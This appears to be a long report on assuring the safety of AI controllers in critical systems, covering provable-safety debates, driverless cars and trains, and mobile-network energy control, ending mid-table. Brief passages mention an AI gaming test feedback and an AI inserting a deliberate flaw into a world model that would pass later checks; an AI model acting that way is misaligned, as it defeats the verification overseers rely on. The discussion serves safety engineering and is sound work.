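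He took an example from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and had proposed DNA-making machines that come with proofs of safety. He thought proving a DNA sequence harmless to people would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would choose the safe sequences, and that the proof would show only that the machine could make nothing else. That proof is much more realistic, but the board would still have to answer the hard biological question of which sequences are safe.

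Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For the battery, the experts could say that the chance of gaining a unit is at least 0.55. The certificate (9/11)^*x* then works for every value in that range, even if the true value changes from hour to hour. But caution has a drawback, as these figures for a battery with no size limit show.

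| Lowest chance of gaining a unit | Highest chance of ever running out from 20 units | Starting reserve needed to get below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03% | 18 units |
| 0.55 | 1.8% | 35 units |
| 0.52 | 20% | 87 units |
| 0.50 | 100% | No reserve is enough |

Much of the disagreement is about which row of the table real systems belong in. Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in reply to Ammann that it was not feasible to build models both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and ARIA's projects would soon provide tests. ARIA has since cancelled the phase that would have tested finished products in physical systems, so his request for a demonstration is still largely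 unmet for those systems.

Hatfield-Dodds also said that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The battery example suggests that a monitor would still be useful, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks the model. He has a better case against the word "guarantee", which people can easily mistake for a promise about the real battery.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for the model being wrong. If its chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that the system stays safe for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is 1 in 10,000, this minimum probability is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. They suggest approving a controller for a limited time and checking it again before it continues.

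They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because people might not be able to read and audit such a model. Their point that every safety method relies on some assumptions about the world is harder to dispute.

Ammann accepts that the approach works best for the predictable systems that ARIA's criteria favoured, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not suit chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but advanced general AI to argue that the world needs it. This is a fair criticism of applying the method to advanced general AI, though it matters less to a funder who only wants a better way to run a power grid.

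### What specifications leave out

The clinic's specification requires only that the battery not run out. A controller could meet it by refusing to power anything. If the clinic adds a rule that the operating theatre must always have electricity, the controller can still switch off the vaccine fridge. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a measure can track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

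Ammann replies that a specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can define the states a system must never enter and leave performance to a separate requirement. She also suggests using AI to search for surprising behaviour that the rules would permit, such as the warm vaccine fridge.

Writing rules for the whole system can also help. Engineers can define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a good mathematical definition of recognising one in a photograph. These approaches work fairly well for batteries and trains, whose hazards engineers have long studied. They help less with a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next.

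### Proofs about large neural networks

Modern AI models are too large for formal verification tools. According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) are far too many. He adds that proofs often leave out the rounding that computers do, so their conclusions may not apply to the program that runs.

Ammann largely agrees, but says that a gatekeeper does not need a proof about the large model. If the model produces a delivery schedule or a short program, the checker can examine that and ignore where it came from. Tegmark described another way around the problem in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. In what he called a toy example, software worked out how a small neural network added numbers, rewrote the method as ordinary code, and proved the code correct for all numbers.

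The difficulty returns when the controller is itself a neural network. ARIA's 2026 thesis says that an exact proof that such a controller keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes training a second network to serve as V. A few lines of algebra can no longer cover every case, so a simple checker would have to divide the possible states into small boxes and examine each one. For a controller that reads ten measurements, with each range cut into 100 pieces, that makes 10^20 boxes. Better methods can rule out many boxes at once, but checking this kind of certificate may still take a lot of computation.

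### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Ammann noted in early 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By 2026, general-purpose AI was helping to verify software in everyday use, such as the zlib compression library. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than feedback from a set of tests.

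This progress weakens the objection about scale, at least for software and simpler controllers. A team that might once have verified only the parts of its code that rarely changed could ask for a new proof after every change. AI can also help people write models and specifications, but Ammann warns against letting it write the models alone, because an error or a deliberate flaw in a model would pass every later check. ARIA now expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. If AI produces those faster than experts can read them, human review will limit how fast the work can go.

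The clinic needs records, not AI-written proofs, to find out whether its probability is 0.60 or 0.55. About 1,500 hours of records would let it estimate the figure to within 0.025 either way with 95% confidence. If it has none, it has to spend two months collecting them, however good its AI is. It may have almost no data on an event that happens once in ten years, such as a flood that cuts off the mains supply. The clinic also needs evidence that the installer used the verified software and connected it to the battery that the model describes. ARIA's 2026 thesis treats this as an open problem, because a regulator who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system being approved.

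## Transport: automated cars in Britain and driverless trains in Germany

A street is harder to model than a clinic's battery, which needed only one probability, because nobody can list everything that might turn up on a street. Two publicly funded projects, a small university pilot on cars and a large industrial project on trains, tried to work out what a convincing safety case would look like for AI that takes over from a driver.

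### SAFER-ADS

ARIA gave £460,000 to SAFER-ADS, one of ARIA's nine pilots, which is based at the University of York. Simon Burton, a professor of systems safety, leads the team. According to the university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the project aimed to find out how companies could safely use frontier models inside a complete automated driving system. All the work was to be done in simulation.

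Engineers have some experience of assuring the safety of a narrow component, such as a neural network that labels objects in camera images, but much less with a large model that interprets the whole scene and decides what the car should do. The team planned to simulate realistic road situations, study how the safety argument changes as the AI's role grows, and write a safety case for the whole driving system that would fit existing car standards.

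Giving AI a larger role in driving makes its specification harder to write. An engineer can require an object detector to find a pedestrian at 50 metres, and then measure how often it does. It is much harder to specify how a car should behave when a cyclist wobbles in front of it and an oncoming van flashes its lights.

### Three car standards and a British law

The University of York illustrates the difficulty with a collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

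ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. A driverless car loses that last protection. But the standard would not have helped much in Tempe, because the sensors worked and the software largely did what its designers had intended.

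ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for situations in which the car would behave dangerously, and try to reduce both the known ones and those nobody has thought of yet.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, covering the choice of model, the data, the safety analysis and the testing. Two Siemens researchers, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the document describes how to develop a safety argument but does not specify the safety requirements that the AI must meet. A company still has to decide how often its pedestrian detector may fail and justify that rate.

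Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But the Act does not set a target crash rate, and a regulator cannot look one up because official statistics do not record how often careful and competent drivers crash.

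### Where machine learning breaks the usual argument

Three members of the York team examined why safety arguments for AI are less certain than those for conventional systems in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They identified several extensions to conventional assurance that together may partly reduce these gaps in certainty.

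Those gaps are easiest to see by comparison with the "4+1" principles of software safety, which Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly set out at the University of York in 2013. Machine learning makes all five principles harder to meet.

- Safety requirements must cover the ways in which software could contribute to a hazard. Engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks that they cannot fully write down, such as recognising a pedestrian, so they can easily leave something out.
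- Requirements must keep their meaning as engineers break them into smaller ones. "Do not hit pedestrians" might become "detect 99% of the pedestrians in these test images". A detector could pass that test and still miss most people in wheelchairs, if the images contain very few of them.
- The software must meet its requirements. An engineer can review ordinary code line by line or prove things about it. The parameters of a neural network have no separate meanings that anyone could review, so most of the evidence comes from tests on a sample of situations.
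- Engineers must find and deal with dangerous behaviour that the design itself introduces. A network might learn to expect pedestrians only near zebra crossings, because that is where most of them appeared in its training data. No existing analysis can be relied on to find every such shortcut.
- The "+1" is that confidence in the other four must match the risk. For conventional software, each safety integrity level comes with a set of recommended development methods. Engineers have no accepted equivalent for machine learning, so they cannot say how much evidence is enough for a given level.

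### A causal model of fog

The team's proposed remedy is a world model that combines rules, probabilities, and causes and effects in a form that people can read and computers can check (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors, *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, 2026). The model sets out the conditions under which a system can operate safely.

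In a later article, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why a model that predicts well is not enough. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. But a safety engineer needs to know what will happen to a particular car if visibility gets worse, which is a question about causes.

An automated car's safe speed depends on how far ahead it can detect obstacles, and fog can shorten that distance. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), but only 18 metres from 12 metres per second. If fog reduces the distance at which the car can detect a pedestrian standing in the road to 30 metres, it can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

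Suppose human drivers slow down to 12 metres per second in fog. Their records will show few collisions, so a model trained on them could predict that fog is fairly safe. A causal model would represent the drivers' choice of speed separately from the effect of fog on detection. An engineer could then keep the speed at 20 metres per second, add fog and see the danger. The engineer could also use the model to set a requirement that the car stay below about 16 metres per second whenever its detection range is 30 metres.

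A gatekeeper would need this sort of model too, but some parts are much easier to build than others. The physics of braking is well known. The effect of fog on a neural network's detection range has to be measured in experiments, and would probably change whenever the company retrained the network. Other drivers' reactions are even harder to model.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with driving examples in which they analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. This mostly helps with the principles about getting requirements right, and less with showing that a frontier model meets them, which was the question SAFER-ADS set out to answer.

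### How many miles are enough?

A company could try to avoid this modelling by driving enough miles to show directly that its cars are safe. The traffic-light calculation works for miles as well as hours. If the chance of a fatal crash is the same on every mile, a car must drive about 3/*r* miles without one before a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r* per mile.

In 2024 about 1,600 people died on the roads of Great Britain, where vehicles travelled about 336 billion miles. That is 4.8 deaths per billion miles. Automated cars would need to drive about 630 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below this. The American rate was higher, at about 12 deaths per billion miles, so the distance needed there would be about 250 million miles.

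Even a car with half the British death rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 630 million miles, so its chance of finishing without any would be only 22%. If careful and competent drivers also have half the average death rate, showing that a car is safer than they are would take about 1.3 billion miles.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument well known. They put the distance needed at 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Many people concluded that nobody could demonstrate safety this way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about that far.

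### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates. Injuries are far more common than deaths (Britain records about 80 casualties for every person killed), so 270 million miles is enough to measure them fairly well. Waymo did the analysis itself, and its choice of comparable drivers affects the result. But its cars would be no better than human drivers only if it had overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold.

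The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. With one death, the distance needed to show that the death rate is below *r* rises from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*. Even if there were no other deaths, 270 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 18 per billion miles, a limit higher than the American average. Leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault would improve the figure, but a fair comparison would have to leave them out for human drivers too.

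The record also covers only certain conditions. Engineers call the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). Under British guidance, an ODD should describe the scenery (such as types of road and junction), the weather and other surroundings, and the traffic. A company might decide that its cars will drive in a particular city at up to 40 miles per hour, but not in snow.

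In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk to safety researchers, Popov (2026) argues that ignoring driving conditions is poor practice. A fleet's overall crash rate is an average of its rates in different conditions, weighted by how much it drives in each. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles on ordinary streets and ten per million near roadworks. If 1% of its miles are near roadworks, its overall rate is 1.09 per million. In a city where 10% of its miles are near roadworks, the rate rises to 1.9, although the car has not changed. Waymo's results in American cities therefore cannot show how its cars would do on a narrow, wet British lane.

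Even accident-free driving can raise the predicted crash rate. One of Popov's examples starts with estimates of how common each of five driving conditions is and how often cars crash in it. The cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, but about half of that distance is in two conditions that were expected to make up only a fifth of it, including by far the most dangerous of the five. By our calculation from his figures, the predicted crash rate for each condition falls, but the overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per thousand miles. A tester who counted only miles and accidents would miss this increase.

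California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to *Fortune*, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

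Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they do not count as injury crashes. They were still dangerous, because a closed stretch of freeway may have workers on it. Most human drivers would understand what a row of police cars across the road meant, even if they had never seen one before. A regulator looking only at injury figures would have missed the problem, so it also needs reports of near misses and tests of rare situations.

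Software updates weaken the record further, because the calculation assumes a single crash rate but the 270 million miles came from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles by January 2025, so it averaged about 12.5 million a month after that. At that pace, one version would need 20 months to cover 250 million miles and more than four years to cover 630 million. Few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long, and doing so would be dangerous if they knew of a fault.

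Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of safety, because most of the system usually stays the same. The company also needs a separate argument that the change has not made anything worse. A good driving record can therefore be an important part of a safety case, but the rest of the case is still needed.

### A train that has to see a fallen tree

Driverless metros have run for years, mostly on closed tracks. Regional trains travel through open country, where a driver has to watch for people, fallen trees and landslides. The German project safe.trAIn studied how AI could take over this task and how to show that it was safe.

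Siemens led the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its 16 partners included software companies, universities, the Fraunhofer research organisation, two standards bodies and three of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* puts the budget at €23 million, part of which the federal government paid.

The rail standard EN 50126 describes how to manage safety over a system's life, and EN 50129 sets out what a safety case for signalling electronics must contain. EU law adds a common method for judging risk, which allows a company to compare a new system with one that people already accept. The project decided that these rules still worked for the train as a whole.

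EN 50716, the standard for railway software, advises against using AI for any function with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, gives SIL 2 as the project's target for obstacle detection, which falls within that range. A company can depart from the standard, but it has to make the whole case for doing so itself.

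Regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the project measured failures per obstacle instead of per hour. The conference talk *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes a target of missing about 1% of obstacles, which the project treated as equal to a human driver's overall performance. The target is at the limit of SIL 2, which requires such a function to fail in less than 1% of cases.

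The change makes testing look far more manageable. By the same calculation as before, 3/0.01 is 300, so a system that detected 300 obstacles in a row would meet the target with 95% confidence. The number is small because every test starts with an obstacle already on the track. If the project waited for obstacles to appear naturally, a hundred trains would take more than three years to encounter 300.

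But choosing the right test cases is harder than collecting enough of them, because the 300 obstacles have to be independent and typical of what trains meet. A hundred video frames of the same person are closer to one test than to a hundred. Tests with three hundred people standing on the track in daylight would show little about whether the system can detect a landslide at night.

### Building the safety case

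The prototype used cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One AI component detected the track, others detected people, and another detected large obstacles. The software combined their outputs to determine whether anything was in the train's way. An error in detecting the track could be as dangerous as missing a person, because the system might place someone standing between the rails outside the train's path.

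The project's safety strategy relied on five kinds of evidence. The engineers had to follow a suitable development process, combine different types of detector, understand why the AI gave its results, test it with real and simulated data, and monitor it in service.

Combining detectors can help a great deal if they fail at different times. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 10% of obstacles. If their mistakes are independent and the train brakes when either detects something, it will miss only 1%. But if thick fog blinds both in 4% of cases, the train will miss at least 4%, however well the detectors work on clear days. The train will also brake for both systems' false alarms, and if it often stops for harmless objects such as plastic bags, it cannot keep to a timetable. Siemens therefore designed the software to brake in some cases when only one system detects something,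 and to wait in others until both agree.

The partners organised the evidence about AI using a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). The developer starts with a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, 22 in this project, and has to show that each one is under control. One weakness is inaccurate labels. People mark the position of the rails in thousands of training images, and if they do this carelessly, the AI will learn to put the track in the wrong place.

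The developer works out what a concern means for the particular system, sets a requirement that someone can check, and then collects measurements. For the labels, a requirement might be that when two people separately mark the rails in the same image, their marks must be within a few centimetres of each other. Choosing that limit is the weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that engineers often cannot work out how such a limit affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to use their judgement.

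The project also tested whether the AI detected obstacles for the right reasons. In one test, the researchers measured how strongly the concept of a person on the rails influenced its detection of an obstacle, and did the same for a vehicle on the rails. The scores were identical. Zeller takes this to mean that the AI was responding to something the two scenes had in common. A system that reacts to the surroundings may fail when a person appears in different ones.

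Another part of the work was an automated system that repeated the relevant tests and updated the evidence in the safety case whenever a developer changed the AI or its data. This is better than counting miles again from zero after each update, although the system can only repeat tests that somebody has thought of and cannot replace the human judgements in the case.

### What remained unproved

Zeller and Schnitzer list four concerns that the project could not show to be under control. They dismiss another, that the meaning of "obstacle" might change over time, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. This reasoning seems right for people but less certain for objects left on the track.

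| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Simulated data | Proof that results from artificial images carry over to real ones |
| Rare situations | A way to find them all, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data |
| Uncertainty | Evidence that the system handles the different kinds of uncertainty well enough |
| Changing data | A trial of existing methods for noticing when conditions or performance change in service |

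The gap in simulated data matters most for this project, which did much of its testing in a virtual railway because test runs on working lines are expensive and hard to arrange. If nobody can show that a simulated person on the track is a good substitute for a real one, passing 300 simulated tests does not establish a 1% failure rate on a real railway.

TÜV Rheinland, one of the partners, examined the trial safety case. In its *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) concluded that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. The tests were too limited, and it was not clear that combining the detectors improved the overall result. The project had considered independent detection paths but, in Röhrig's view, had not really put them into practice. It had also not checked the software tools used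 to build the AI, although a faulty tool could affect the finished product.

Testing revealed some dangerous errors that nobody could fix, because retraining an AI to correct one mistake can cause others. The partners added a "section 2½" to the standard safety case to record such errors. This is a sensible way to disclose the problem, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to approve a train with a known fault that its makers cannot remove.

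The project did not aim to produce a complete safety case, and a shortage of test data delayed the work by three months. Röhrig thought the basic method was promising but needed to be carried out more fully and precisely. More money could pay for more tests and better data, but it might not solve the problems of choosing representative tests and setting limits. Röhrig also concluded that the method was too closely tied to this one system to become a standard, so another company would have to build and defend its own argument.

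### A company consortium and a university pilot

The German project had roughly forty times the budget of SAFER-ADS. It could use Siemens' train recordings and computers, and the results of earlier research into how well human drivers spot obstacles. It had inspectors among its partners from the beginning. These resources let it build a prototype, test it and find out exactly where the safety case was weak.

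Commercial secrecy limited what others could learn. Siemens Mobility's published report includes a deliberately blurred diagram of the system's components. But the project produced two published specifications, one on the vocabulary of AI in railways and one on how to describe a train's ODD. Other railway companies can use both, which supports the argument for public funding of shared methods.

TÜV Rheinland was not fully independent, because it received money from the project and led the work on what the safety case should contain. If anything, this makes its criticism more believable, since it had reasons to be lenient. An inspector who had worked so closely on a real product would find it harder to persuade the public that an approval was impartial.

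SAFER-ADS cost far less and addressed a more general question. Its causal models could in principle apply to trains or medical devices as well as cars, and the researchers have no vehicle to sell. But a university team working in simulation cannot find out how well its method works with a company's real data, delays and trade secrets. ARIA's second phase could have paid for testing this.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* describes a British partnership between Wayve, which develops AI for driving, and safety researchers at the University of Warwick. Wayve contributes its AI expertise, and the university contributes its experience of testing automated vehicles. Such a project can be much smaller than safe.trAIn and still involve a system that a company intends to sell. But the university needs enough independence to publish bad results.

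Germany has also continued with a more limited task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2026), the rail industry's digitalisation programme, describes AutomatedTrain, a project with about €42 million of federal money that ran from July 2023 to September 2026. Its partners fitted two trains with sensors and aimed to have them prepare for service and travel to and from their parking tracks without a driver. Trains on such trips usually carry no passengers and move slowly, so the system has more time to stop and a failure puts fewer people at risk.

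## Telecoms: switching off mobile cells to save energy

Net AI, a University of Edinburgh spin-out, won one of ARIA's nine pilots for its work on AI that saves electricity by switching off parts of a mobile network. Unlike a train, which can usually stop if its obstacle detector fails, a mobile network has to keep working because somebody may be using it to call an ambulance.

According to the Bayes Centre, the university's AI and data science hub, Net AI first sold software that measured demand for each type of service, so that operators could divide one 5G network into several virtual ones. The market was not ready for it. When the war in Ukraine pushed up energy prices, Net AI turned to cutting operators' electricity bills.

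### Why the masts use most of the electricity

The radio access network (RAN) is the masts, antennas and other equipment that link phones to the rest of the network. *An Evaluation of RAN Sustainability Strategies in Production Networks* (Martínez-Durive, Suáres-Varela and colleagues) puts its share of a typical operator's energy costs at 73%. *A Survey on AI-driven Energy Optimisation* (Sthankiya, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it accounts for 87% of the energy used to run the network itself.

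The share is so high partly because an operator needs thousands of masts close to its customers, and builds them for the busiest hour. The equipment also uses a lot of power when it has little to do. Sthankiya and colleagues describe a standard model of a 4G base station from EARTH, an earlier EU-funded project:

power = *M* × (*P*₀ + Δ × *P*out)

Here *M* is the number of antennas, *P*₀ is the power each one uses however little it transmits, *P*out is the radio power it transmits, and Δ is the extra electricity needed for each watt transmitted. EARTH's values for a large base station were 130 watts for *P*₀ and 4.7 for Δ, with a maximum output of 20 watts. An antenna therefore uses 224 watts at full output and 139 watts at a tenth of full output.

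The same antenna uses 75 watts when asleep. If a neighbouring antenna has to transmit 2 more watts to take over its traffic, the neighbour consumes about 9 more watts, and the network saves 55 watts overall. Newer equipment can sleep more deeply and save more.

### Forecast, sleep and wake

A mast usually carries several cells, each serving one area on one frequency band. Low-frequency signals travel further, so operators use them for basic coverage. High-frequency cells add capacity at busy times, and these are the ones operators can switch off when traffic is low.

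Catalan-Cid, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Demo*, describe a control loop that puts mobile cells to sleep to save energy, which they built in the EU project BeGREEN. A forecasting model uses each cell's current load and number of connected users to predict its load in the next period. A planning program uses these forecasts and each cell's energy-efficiency score to pick cells that could sleep or should wake. It passes an energy target to a faster program, which chooses the action for each cell. Before a cell goes to sleep, its users move to a neighbouring cell. The planning program then checks the energy scores again to see whether the change helped.

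Many operators use a simpler method, often only at night. They put spare cells to sleep when the load falls below a fixed threshold and wake them when it rises above a second, higher one. The gap between the thresholds stops cells from switching on and off every few minutes.

Martínez-Durive and colleagues tested five policies that use thresholds to decide when to switch off cells. The tests ran in an operator's live network, in a dense region and a sparse one with roughly a thousand 4G antennas each. The same thresholds were too cautious for some cells and disruptive for others, and far more cells stayed on than demand required. The researchers suggest using machine learning to adjust the thresholds, and considering the load on nearby cells. This is a reasonable case for AI, although simple thresholds already achieve part of the possible saving.

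### Why a low forecast costs more than a high one

Suppose a cell can carry 50 calls at once, and the forecast demand would keep 38 of those places busy on average. By the standard formula for telephone traffic, the cell will refuse about 1% of calls. If demand is 20% higher than forecast, it will refuse about 6%, and if demand is 20% lower, about 0.03%. Demand 20% above forecast therefore raises the refusal rate about five times as much as demand 20% below forecast lowers it.

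A spare cell with four of EARTH's antennas saves 220 watts when it sleeps, or about 1.4 pence every 15 minutes at 25 pence per kilowatt-hour. If sleeping at the wrong time costs the operator £2 in complaints and lost customers, the cell should sleep only when the chance that people will need it during those 15 minutes is below about 0.7%.

More generally, let *c*ᵤ be the cost of each missing unit of capacity and *c*ₒ the cost of each unnecessary unit. The cheapest plan provides enough capacity to meet demand with probability *c*ᵤ/(*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ), which is 90% when a missing unit costs nine times as much as an unnecessary one. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), a University of Edinburgh thesis, trains its software with this kind of cost and expresses the cost of each broken service agreement as a multiple of the capacity needed for peak demand.

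Net AI deliberately biases its forecasts against underestimating demand, but this caution can defeat the system's purpose by keeping cells switched on. In tests reported in *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks* (2026), the best cautious model cut operating costs by 43.6% compared with the strongest ordinary forecast. However, the cautious models forecast a need for so much capacity that almost no cell could sleep, and the saving from cell sleep was 0%. The cost reduction came from adjusting how much capacity each active cell used.

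### A specification for a sleep controller

Some failures should not have a price at all. An operator would not want its software to weigh an unanswered emergency call against 1.4 pence of electricity, so that requirement belongs in the specification. A plausible version, with illustrative limits, might be:

- Coverage. Every place that has a signal when all cells are awake keeps a signal from at least one cell.
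- Emergency calls. No emergency call fails that would have succeeded with every cell awake.
- Blocked connections. In any 15-minute period, the chance that a cell refuses more than 1% of attempted connections is below 1 in 10,000.
- Waking time. A sleeping cell carries traffic again within three minutes of the order to wake.

The coverage rule is the easiest to enforce. A small program could keep a list of the cells that back up each spare cell, and block any order that would leave an area without coverage. Engineers could verify this program without having to verify the AI forecaster, as with the traffic lights. They would still have to measure the signal on the ground, because a new building can create a gap missing from the operator's map.

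The time a spare cell takes to wake determines how early the controller must act. If the load on a coverage cell never rises by more than five percentage points a minute, the controller has to wake the spare cell by the time the load reaches 85%. Outside a stadium, where the load might rise by 30 points a minute, it would have to act at 10%, so spare cells there should stay awake on match days. *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* (2024) notes that waking a cell late can degrade service even when the decision to put it to sleep was sensible.

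The limit on blocked connections is much harder to guarantee, because the guarantee needs a world model of what customers will do. *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (2024) attempts something similar with PRISM, the tool that one of ARIA's other pilots uses. It models phones as becoming active or inactive with certain probabilities, and finds that AI predictions can improve both energy use and availability. But it assumes that the AI can learn those probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, the result has the same weakness as the guarantee for the clinic's battery.

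Other researchers rely on learning or measurement instead of proof. The controller in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) chooses between active, light-sleep and deep-sleep modes, and receives feedback when it breaks a service limit. This should make violations rarer but cannot rule them out in conditions the controller has not encountered. In *Energy Savings under Performance Constraints via Carrier Shutdown with Bayesian Learning*, Maggi, Mihailescu and colleagues (2023) adjusted the sleep thresholds for each part of a live 4G network to keep the probability of acceptable service above a set value. Base stations used 11% less power and the network met its service targets. The researchers all worked for Nokia, which sells mobile network equipment.

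*Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (2026) proposes simulating each action, including how other controllers might respond, before applying it to the network. This is close to a gatekeeper, but the simulator is learned from data, so engineers could not inspect its assumptions.

### Ten mistakes a day

Telecoms engineers traditionally aim for 99.999% availability, or "five nines", which allows about 5.3 minutes of outage a year. Individual masts often miss this target, but it is a useful test of a sleep controller.

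A network of 10,000 cells that each make a decision every 15 minutes makes 960,000 decisions a day. If 99.9% of them are right, 960 are wrong. Many of these errors will only waste electricity by keeping a cell awake. But suppose half of the errors leave a cell asleep for 15 minutes while people need it. The average cell would then be unavailable for 263 minutes a year, fifty times the five-nines allowance. To stay within that allowance, the whole network could make only about ten such errors a day, even if nothing else went wrong. A controller that made a tenth as many errors would still leave cells asleep when needed nearly fifty times a day.

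If a cell is switched off at the wrong time but a low-frequency cell still covers the area, most customers keep their connection and just get slower data. An operator probably gains more safety from a simple rule that never switches off the coverage cells than from years of work on better forecasts.

Mistakes can also cluster in ways that a daily average doesn't show. During a flood, for example, more people than usual need to call for help, and a forecasting model trained on ordinary weeks is likely to be wrong across a whole town at once. An operator should therefore test the controller separately on such days and have a way to switch every cell back on immediately. VanillaPlus reports that in a trial with the Japanese operator KDDI, Nokia's software switched cells back on whenever performance dropped unexpectedly, and staff could override it at any time.

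### What the law asks of operators

British law requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises". The term includes anything that harms a network's availability or performance, even if no attacker is involved, so switching off a cell at the wrong time could count. Operators must report significant cases to the communications regulator, which can fine them up to 10% of their turnover for breaking their security duties. They must also take all necessary measures to give customers uninterrupted access to the emergency services. In 2024 the regulator fined BT £17.5 million after nearly 14,000 emergency calls failed to connect during a fault in 2023.

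EU law imposes similar duties and sets reporting deadlines. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Programs that control mobile cells can work against each other. Suppose cells A and B cover the same street. One program switches off A because B is on, while another switches off B because A is on. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the street without a signal. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes standards for combining equipment from different suppliers, includes a function for managing such conflicts in its design. If two programs try to change the same setting, the network can detect the conflict before either acts. Conflicts are much harder to detect when programs change different settings that have a combined effect, such as when one tilts an antenna and another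 moves phones between cells. Often the network can only watch for a drop in service and then reverse the change.

These duties apply whether a person, a timetable or an AI makes the decision. They do not set a maximum error rate for an AI controller or require a safety case before an operator uses one. Ofcom, the British regulator, says the sector may use AI to manage networks in future. The European Commission would not class a load forecaster as high-risk under the AI Act, but the status of a system that acts on the forecast is less clear, because its failure could cut people off from emergency help.

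An operator can generally let AI switch its cells without asking a regulator first, so the approval deadlock that holds back trains is mostly absent here. Operators themselves are cautious, however. *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026), from the industry's trade body, GSMA, finds that most are still running pilots, and that wider use will require trust, systems that work together, and carefully controlled changes.

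### What the trials saved

Most savings figures from live networks come from companies with something to sell. For example, *MTN and ZTE announce successful AI-led energy-saving trial* reports a test by an operator and its supplier, and P.I. Works describes its own software. Converge Digest and GSMA's *Ericsson* report the same trial by Vodafone and Ericsson, and the Bayes Centre gives Net AI's figures.

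| Company figures | Reported saving | Compared with |
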